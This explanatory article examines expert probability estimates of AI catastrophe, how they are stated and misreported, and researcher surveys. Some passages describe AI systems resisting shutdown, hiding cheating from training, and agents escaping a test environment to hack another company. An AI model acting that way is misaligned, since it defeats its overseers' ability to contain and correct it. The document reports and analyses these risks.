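# Expert Estimates of Catastrophic Risk from AGI and How Scientists Communicate Them

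## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. Scientists, company leaders and forecasters have estimated the probability that it leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates ranging from zero, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, given by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what is likely to happen, and partly because they use the same name for different questions.

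### The systems and the two routes to disaster

Growiec and Prettner give the usual definition of AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but they work with a stricter one, "transformative AI", which does every economically valuable task better than people can. Some writers think AI already meets the looser definition, while the forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collect for the stricter one run from 2027 to 2047. So "the risk once AGI arrives" may refer to a period that has already begun or to one that is two decades away, depending on the speaker.

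Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect it to arrive quickly once AI can do AI research, since each system could then help build a better successor. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. In Growiec and Prettner's example, a sufficiently powerful system pursuing some other goal as far as it could would use more and more energy, which is finite and which people need.

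Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that experts mostly worry about two routes to catastrophe: people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. In the first case, the harm is deliberate and the AI may work exactly as designed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that AI could let one motivated person do what once took a team of specialists and a large budget, such as designing a new pathogen.

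The second route is loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This covers both people passively handing control over and AI actively undermining the measures meant to contain it. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect each. People may gradually hand control to machines through sensible business decisions, because a firm that keeps slow human decisions in the loop will lose to a competitor that does not. AI may resist containment because a system with almost any open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal.

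*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control), and systemic risks, which arise from AI's spread through the economy and society. The third group overlaps with the passive kind of loss of control. To interpret an estimate, readers need to know which routes to catastrophe the speaker counted. Growiec and Prettner model only takeover by AI and note that adding accidents and misuse would raise the total risk.

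### A probability for something that happens once

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly someone believes it will happen. An insurer can calculate how often houses catch fire from past cases, but nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, because there are no past cases. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has followed 20% of the time in some set of similar situations.

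Such a number still has meaning. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening should not care whether a prize depends on that event or on blindly drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. People often reason this way about one-off events, as when a lawyer estimates the odds of winning a particular trial. For extinction, the prize has to be imaginary, because nobody would be left to collect it. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that forecasts on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, probably lean optimistic for a similar reason, since losing points does not matter if everybody dies.

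A subjective probability can be checked for consistency and calibration. Estimates are inconsistent if, for example, a forecaster gives extinction a higher chance than "extinction or permanent disempowerment", since the second includes the first. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% on a hundred different questions, about ten of the events should occur. Calibration on political or economic questions is some evidence of a forecaster's judgement, but there will never be enough resolved extinction questions to measure calibration on them. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not show that a 2026 estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by then was wrong.

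People who give the same probability can differ widely in how firmly they hold it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate of 10 to 20% usually circulates without a full definition, told CNN that anyone giving such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders interpret it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing. An aircraft engineer's estimate of one in ten, based on years of tests, would hardly change after one more test, whereas a researcher's gut estimate about superintelligence might double in a week.

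### Outcome, deadline and condition

An estimate is incomplete until it specifies what happens, by when, and on what assumptions.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies that later sections describe, is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold near 10%, but they count people affected rather than killed, and they consider whether civilisation can recover the more fundamental difference. The two categories overlap, but some events belong to only one. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild. If an AI takeover left everyone alive and comfortable but permanently powerless, it would be an existential catastrophe with no deaths.

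One person's estimate can more than double depending on the outcome in question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. The last category included permanent dystopias and unwise commitments that no AI forced on anyone. Christiano added that the numbers were rough enough to change from day to day. Growiec and Prettner's list gives only "about 50%" for him.

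Readers can also misinterpret estimates by overlooking their deadlines. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces both posts. Coxon gave no probability and a deadline a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. A reader who combined the two posts might think they gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither of them did.

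Hubinger's post is unusually complete, giving an outcome (all humans die), a deadline and a lower bound. It states no condition, so the figure most naturally covers all scenarios, including those where safety work succeeds. But *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", which is a different claim. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, the chance of having proper safeguards is 50%, and the risk with them is 1%. The risk without them is then 19%, because the overall risk is the average of the two.

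### Where p(doom) came from

The term p(doom) began as insiders' shorthand, based on the notation p(X), which in probability theory means the probability of X. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, was a sceptic who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He meant the end of the world in general, and his examples included the Doomsday Clock. AI researchers adopted the term, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and other prominent scientists began to warn about AI.

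The notation p(doom) refers to an event without defining it, giving a date, or stating any conditions. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that people worried about AI should drop the term. King listed several possible meanings: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. These could have very different probabilities.

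A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* shows how two people can misunderstand each other's estimates without noticing. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, by which she means disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, by which he means extinction. They seem far apart, but Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They actually disagree about whether progress justifies disempowerment, which they can't tell from comparing the two numbers.

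### Converting between time horizons

Estimates with different deadlines must be converted to the same period before they can be compared. The simplest conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. For a 10% risk within ten years, this must equal 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. Over thirty years, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the risk is about 27%. This is less than three times 10% because the risk in each later decade applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. By the same method, a 10% risk over thirty years is equivalent to about 3.5% over ten.

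| Stated estimate | Risk in one year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% within 30 years | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% within 100 years | 0.11% | 1.05% | 3.1% | 10% |

The constant rate is a simplifying assumption, and few of the people giving estimates would accept its implications. Growiec and Prettner note that under any constant risk, extinction is certain eventually, after an average of one divided by the yearly rate. At 1.05% a year, that is about 95 years. Many who fear AI instead expect a dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence, and much less danger afterwards if humanity survives it. Someone with that view could consistently say 10% by 2036 and only 13% by 2056. The table is useful for spotting estimates that only look alike, but it does not show what a person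 would have answered for another date.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date and, if it does, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by that date. Their unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. This excludes catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of AGI, whose probability would have to be added separately.

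Splitting the estimate into the chance that AGI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does shows where people disagree. Two researchers may both put the risk at 20% if AGI arrives, while one gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the date and the other 90%. Their overall estimates are then 2% and 18%. They disagree only about whether AGI will arrive by then, so evidence about the difficulty of alignment would not resolve their disagreement. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed making this split standard.

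Growiec and Prettner carry the division further. Their four probabilities are that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned (*p*₃), and that a system with good goals at the start cannot be corrected when they later go wrong (*p*₄). Doom can come through initial misalignment or through the later kind, so

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

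Someone with no idea might set all four probabilities at 50%, which gives 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI is coming, but puts takeover at 30%, misalignment at 30% and failure of correction at 50%, gets 19.5%. The totals are nearly the same, but the first person is unsure whether the technology will arrive, while the second thinks people will probably stay in charge of it. Growiec and Prettner invented these inputs for illustration. As of April 2026, they knew of no study that had asked experts for the four numbers separately.

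### Medians, means and experts

Surveys usually report a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. A single high answer can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. If the last person had answered 10% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would be 5.2%.

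Journalists often blur the difference between the median and the mean. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% an "average", which most readers would take for the mean, though the mean was nearly three times as high. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, but it doesn't show how many answered exactly 5%.

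The word "expert" is just as vague. The respondents to that survey had published peer-reviewed AI research, so they know the technology, but they may not have studied how it could cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers do study this, but people who already think the danger is serious are more likely to choose that job. Superforecasters have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about politics and economics, but often have no background in AI. The forecasting studies compare them with domain experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the risk in question. AI company employees may have seen unreleased systems, but they may also own shares in the company whose product they are judging. These groups overlap. Hubinger, for example, is an AI researcher, a safety researcher and an Anthropic employee.

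## What have prominent scientists and company leaders said?

Most of the famous estimates come from interviews in which a journalist asked for a number and the speaker answered in a sentence or two. The same person may describe the outcome differently from one interview to the next, and newspapers often change the wording again. Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example, and he has given more of these answers than almost anyone else.

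### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. For most of his career he worried about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, rather than extinction. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before" but now sees a significant chance of it.

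In March 2023, while Geoffrey Hinton still worked at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him for the odds of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and put them between "naught percent and 100 percent", then said that outcome was "not inconceivable". Articles often repeated only the last phrase, so a forum user posted the whole exchange as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. In the full answer, Hinton hoped that sensible people would develop AI so that it does not wipe us out, and worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

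Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without being restricted by his ties to the company, according to Nolan's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He had some regrets about his life's work, and told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise (Fortune, 2023).

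Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He changed his mind partly because Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he took as a sign of real understanding. He had also come to think that digital systems learn better than brains do. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different material and then pool what they have learned, while people must pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and teaching.

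The estimate most often attributed to Hinton dates from December 2024, when he appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. He had previously put the risk at 10% within thirty years. Asked whether he had changed his analysis, he said "Not really, 10% to 20%." When the guest editor, former chancellor Sajid Javid, said he was going up, Hinton replied "If anything." Many outlets reported this exchange as a clear increase. In Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024), the first sentence is about extinction within three decades, and the second gives 10 to 20% for "catastrophic consequences for humanity", which could include disasters much milder than extinction.

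Hinton argued on the programme that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. According to ZME Science, the only example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which he said had taken a lot of evolution to produce. He said we would be like three-year-olds compared with advanced AI. At the 2025 Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports that he expected attempts to keep humans dominant to fail once AI is smarter than its creators.

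In a question-and-answer session published in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, Hinton said that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%. He usually gave the 10 to 20% figure instead because other people he knew thought the risk was lower, and that range was plausible once he took their opinions into account.

It can be reasonable to adjust an estimate this way. An expert whose equally well-informed colleagues reached a lower number from the same evidence may be the one who is mistaken. But the adjustment distorts the result when someone later combines the published estimates. Suppose three experts privately believe 60%, 10% and 2%, for an average of 24%. If the first publishes 20% out of respect for the other two, the average of the published figures falls to about 11%, because the opinions of the two less worried experts are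 counted twice. An estimate is also harder to interpret when the audience does not know whether it has been adjusted.

Hinton described the disagreement behind his adjustment in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, which Singju Post transcribed. He contrasted his friend Yann LeCun, who thinks people will always stay in control, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will certainly wipe us out if anyone builds it. Hinton called both positions extreme, said he did not know where the truth lay between them, and described his 10 to 20% estimate as "just gut".

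Geoffrey Hinton changed the outcome and the deadline in his estimates several times that year. In April he told CBS there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes this as a risk that AI "eventually" does so, with no deadline. In July, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. At the Ai4 conference in August he gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity, again without a date. The percentages were similar each time, so readers who saw only those would have missed the changes.

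Hinton has been open about how little supports these numbers. He called the April 2025 figure a "wild guess" and used the same words on CNN over a year later. He was more confident about a much weaker claim, that the chance of AI taking over is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. Nolan quotes him as saying that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that, but LeCun and Yudkowsky do not.

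On 9 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He answered that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes both remarks but introduces them with the claim that Hinton had told the BBC the probability was over 10%. He had only accepted the question's figure of 10% as reasonable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), wrongly credited the original estimate to Coxon instead of his colleague Evan Hubinger.

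In the same interview, Hinton said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He also said he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. 凤凰网 presents these figures as how soon a catastrophe could happen. But 30 to 50 years is also the range he gave in 2023 for AI becoming smarter than people, so he may have meant that milestone.

Six weeks later, on 21 October, El País published Alpañés's (2026) interview with Hinton, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. The headline quotes him as saying he is not a doomer and sees "a 1% chance it will destroy us". If he meant the same outcome and the same decade as on *Newsnight*, his estimate had fallen tenfold, to a number he had recently called silly. He may have had a narrower event or a shorter period in mind, or he may have meant "at least 1%", as he had on CBS. He still seemed worried in November,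 when he told Channel 4 News that companies were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. Like Hinton, he became seriously worried in early 2023, after ChatGPT came out. That July, he told the US Senate that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within years or decades.

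The same month, he told Australia's ABC that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%, and explained his reasoning. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI itself or people using it would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so some other consideration must have lowered the total. His estimate is still more informative than most public ones, because readers can see which input they disagree with. It also includes deliberate misuse by people, which Hinton's estimates of an AI takeover leave out.

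Since then Bengio has relied less on a particular number and has mainly argued that even a small risk is unacceptable. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it was too much. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, before counting any future generations.

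This argument does not depend on choosing between Hinton's estimate and Bengio's own. It does require the probability to be around 1% rather than, say, one in a billion, because society cannot reorganise itself around every imaginable disaster. LeCun and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, would dispute that the probability is that high. Slowing AI down could also cause deaths, for example by delaying medical treatments, and a full comparison would have to count them.

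In a blog post of 11 September 2026, summarised in 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Bengio warned that AI systems now have the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways. He said recent incidents had shown them planning over days or weeks, and he expected the danger to become much worse if their long-term planning kept improving.

Bengio also worried that attempts to fix misalignment might be hiding it. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them. If they catch only some of a model's cheating, training discourages that cheating and rewards the rest. The model could then seem better behaved when it is only harder to catch. This concern does not give a probability of catastrophe, but it is easier to check than an estimate of one. Bengio called for more research on monitoring what AI systems do, what they write while reasoning and what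 happens inside their networks.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, later led AI research at Meta, and then founded the company AMI Labs. Growiec and Prettner list his estimate as zero. Hinton, talking to Bartlett, used him as an example of people who say less than 1%. Axios quotes LeCun as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Turning that comparison into a number would require his estimate for nuclear war.

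One of his reasons comes from *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in *Scientific American* in which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people wrongly connect intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans want to survive and gain status because evolution gave them those drives, they said, and a machine, which did not evolve, will not have them unless somebody builds them in. On this view, Hinton's comparison with babies and three-year-olds fails because all his examples are evolved animals.

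The usual reply is that a machine may seek power without any such drive, because power is useful for almost any goal. In response, LeCun proposes building AI that chooses each action by searching for one that achieves its objective without breaking built-in guardrails. This design would make the system obedient, and engineers would improve the guardrails over time, much as they made jet engines safe. He also expects that if someone builds a harmful AI, other people will have better AI to stop it.

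LeCun also thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level AI. For years he has argued that they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a proper understanding of the physical world, and that a house cat is smarter in important ways. If he is right, dangerous AI is further away than the worried scientists believe, and its design will be different from anything they can study now.

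The claim about planning looks weaker after the incidents Bengio described. The claim about guardrails is harder to judge, because nobody has built a highly capable system of the kind LeCun proposes. He has criticised language models as impossible to fully control, so his confidence depends partly on companies switching to a different design before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. But the leading companies have kept building on language models.

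### Jensen Huang

Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most leading AI companies use to train their models, but he is not an AI scientist. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A few days later, on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, he said of Hinton's 10% estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

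Huang is right that the 10% figure isn't derived from data, and Hinton agrees. They disagree about whether experts should state such a number publicly. Huang thinks doing so is irresponsible and harmful, for instance because it makes young people afraid that a degree will be useless. But his own 0% has no more data behind it than Hinton's 10%, and taken literally it is a much stronger claim. He could defend it as an everyday way of saying "negligible", especially since the deadline is only four years away.

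He also objected to the record of people who predict disaster, which he called "literally horrible". *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his example was Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton gave that advice in 2016, predicting that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, so it is fair to hold this bad forecast against him. But it is only one forecast, and Hinton has also underestimated AI, which he says has developed faster than he expected.

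Huang has suggested that AI leaders who warn of disaster have hidden motives, and the headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, comes from that accusation. Scribner adds that he thinks some of the talk is meant to bring in business for cybersecurity companies. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia earns more when AI companies build faster. Anthropic sells AI too, and a company can benefit when people think its product is powerful. These motives are good reasons to examine each side's claims more carefully, but we can't determine the risk from them.

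Huang's 0% reflects his view of AI safety as ordinary engineering. He and Klein spent much of their conversation on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Huang thought the testers should have isolated the agents properly and the developers should have told the agents which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. According to 董, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, similarly blamed break-outs of this kind on weak containment, not on any inner push towards autonomy.

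Huang is less relaxed about the risk than one might guess from his number. He told Klein that if the labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors and expected companies to spend far more on checking their systems. He seems to assume that companies will not release what they cannot control. Klein pointed to a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees who said that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody is forcing companies to ship untested products. Someone who accepts the employees' account could agree with Huang about the engineering and still think the risk is well above zero.

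### Other leaders and researchers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2023 podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25%. He included misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Fortune (2026) puts this next to Hinton's estimate of extinction and says that the future going badly means "our existence". Amodei's phrase is much vaguer, and would naturally cover an AI-assisted dictatorship that killed relatively few people.

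Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20%". A year later Hinton told CBS that he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Lists of risk estimates usually give the two men separate rows, which makes their estimates look independent.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed the worst case without giving a probability. In January 2023 he described it as "lights out for all of us", and more recently he told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, declined to give a p(doom) in a 2025 podcast because a number would suggest precision that does not exist, but he called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Fortune "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond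 that would be guessing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, mostly argues that AI developers should have to estimate the risk themselves and show regulators that it is extremely low, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must do for a meltdown. He points out that some AI company leaders give odds of catastrophe that no regulator would accept for a nuclear plant.

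At the high end, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. His estimate is conditional on someone building it under those conditions, which he campaigns to prevent. Roman Yampolskiy has given estimates as high as 99.99%. In a 2024 podcast, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%. He does not believe that anyone can control a superintelligence indefinitely, and over a century even rare failures would have many chances to happen.

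### Comparing the estimates

The table leaves a cell blank where the speaker did not specify an outcome or a deadline.

| Speaker and date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, June 2024 (own view) | Above 50% | Existential threat | |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | |
| Hinton, July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
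| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | |
| Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | |
| LeCun | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | | |
| Huang, September 2026 | 0% | End of the world | 2030 |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | |
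| Musk, March 2024 | 10–20% | End of humanity | |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Non-zero | | |
| Ibrahim, August 2026 | "Not zero" | | |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Most likely result | Everyone dies, if superhuman AI is built | |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% | Human extinction | 100 years |

Few of these rows have both an outcome and a deadline. We can convert those that do to a common period if we assume the same risk every year. Hinton's December 2024 estimate comes to between 3.5% and 7% over ten years, compared with the 10% he accepted in September 2026. The risk his answers implied for the next decade had therefore gone up by between 40% and almost 200%, even though they had all sounded like "10 to 20%".

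That does not have to mean Hinton became more pessimistic about how things will end. If he had always thought there was a 15% chance of extinction once AI overtook people, but came to expect AI to overtake people sooner, the risk in the next decade would rise while the total stayed the same. His comments about shrinking time horizons fit this explanation well.

Converting Yampolskiy's figure to a ten-year risk brings it somewhat closer to the others. At a constant rate, a 99.9% risk over a century is about 50% over ten years, which is five times Hinton's 10% rather than ten times. Part of the gap therefore comes from the different time spans, but they still disagree a great deal, and the constant rate may badly misrepresent what Yampolskiy expects.

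Huang and Hinton may also disagree less about 2030 than they appear to. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. If the danger only begins when AI overtakes people, and that is still six or seven years away, Hinton's estimate for 2030 would also be close to zero. Klein made the comparison harder by asking Huang about the collapse of society, which is a different outcome from the end of the world or extinction.

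Lists that rank people by a single number hide all of this. In the Axios roundup, Amodei's 10 to 25% makes him look slightly more worried than Hinton, at 10 to 20%. Hinton would rank far above Amodei if the list used his own view from 2024, and near LeCun if it used the El País headline. Yudkowsky's place depends on a condition that such lists leave out. Someone who shared his near-certainty, but gave superhuman AI only a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, would rank next to Musk on a list for that decade.

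## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Famous scientists may hold unusual views, so several groups have asked many AI researchers the same questions. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. In the 2023 round, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, as mentioned earlier, but it was 10% when the question was worded differently.

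AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The figures below therefore show what researchers thought in late 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release.

### How the 2023 survey worked

For its survey, AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 emails bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses.

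The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they took part. But it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. After two weeks and at least four reminders, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses.

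To cover many topics without making the survey long, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. Almost everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

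The second question had three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each person received one at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording, medians and means.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
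| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the third row, the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but wording alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two surveys.

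Almost all respondents (95%) answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. Some readers saw that only 655 people had answered the 100-year version and mistakenly concluded that most respondents had skipped the subject.

### Optimists who see a real danger

On average, respondents gave advanced AI a 52% chance of a good outcome, a 27% chance of a bad one and a 21% chance of a roughly neutral one. About 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought a bad outcome more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

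Their other answers also make it hard to sort them into two camps. Of the respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one.

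The survey also listed eleven worrying scenarios. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Earlier surveys

Surveys of researchers about this risk go back at least to 1973, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

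Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the results of a more detailed questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Assuming such a machine would exist, respondents on average put the probability of an "existential catastrophe" at 18%. The four groups surveyed gave very different answers.

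| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

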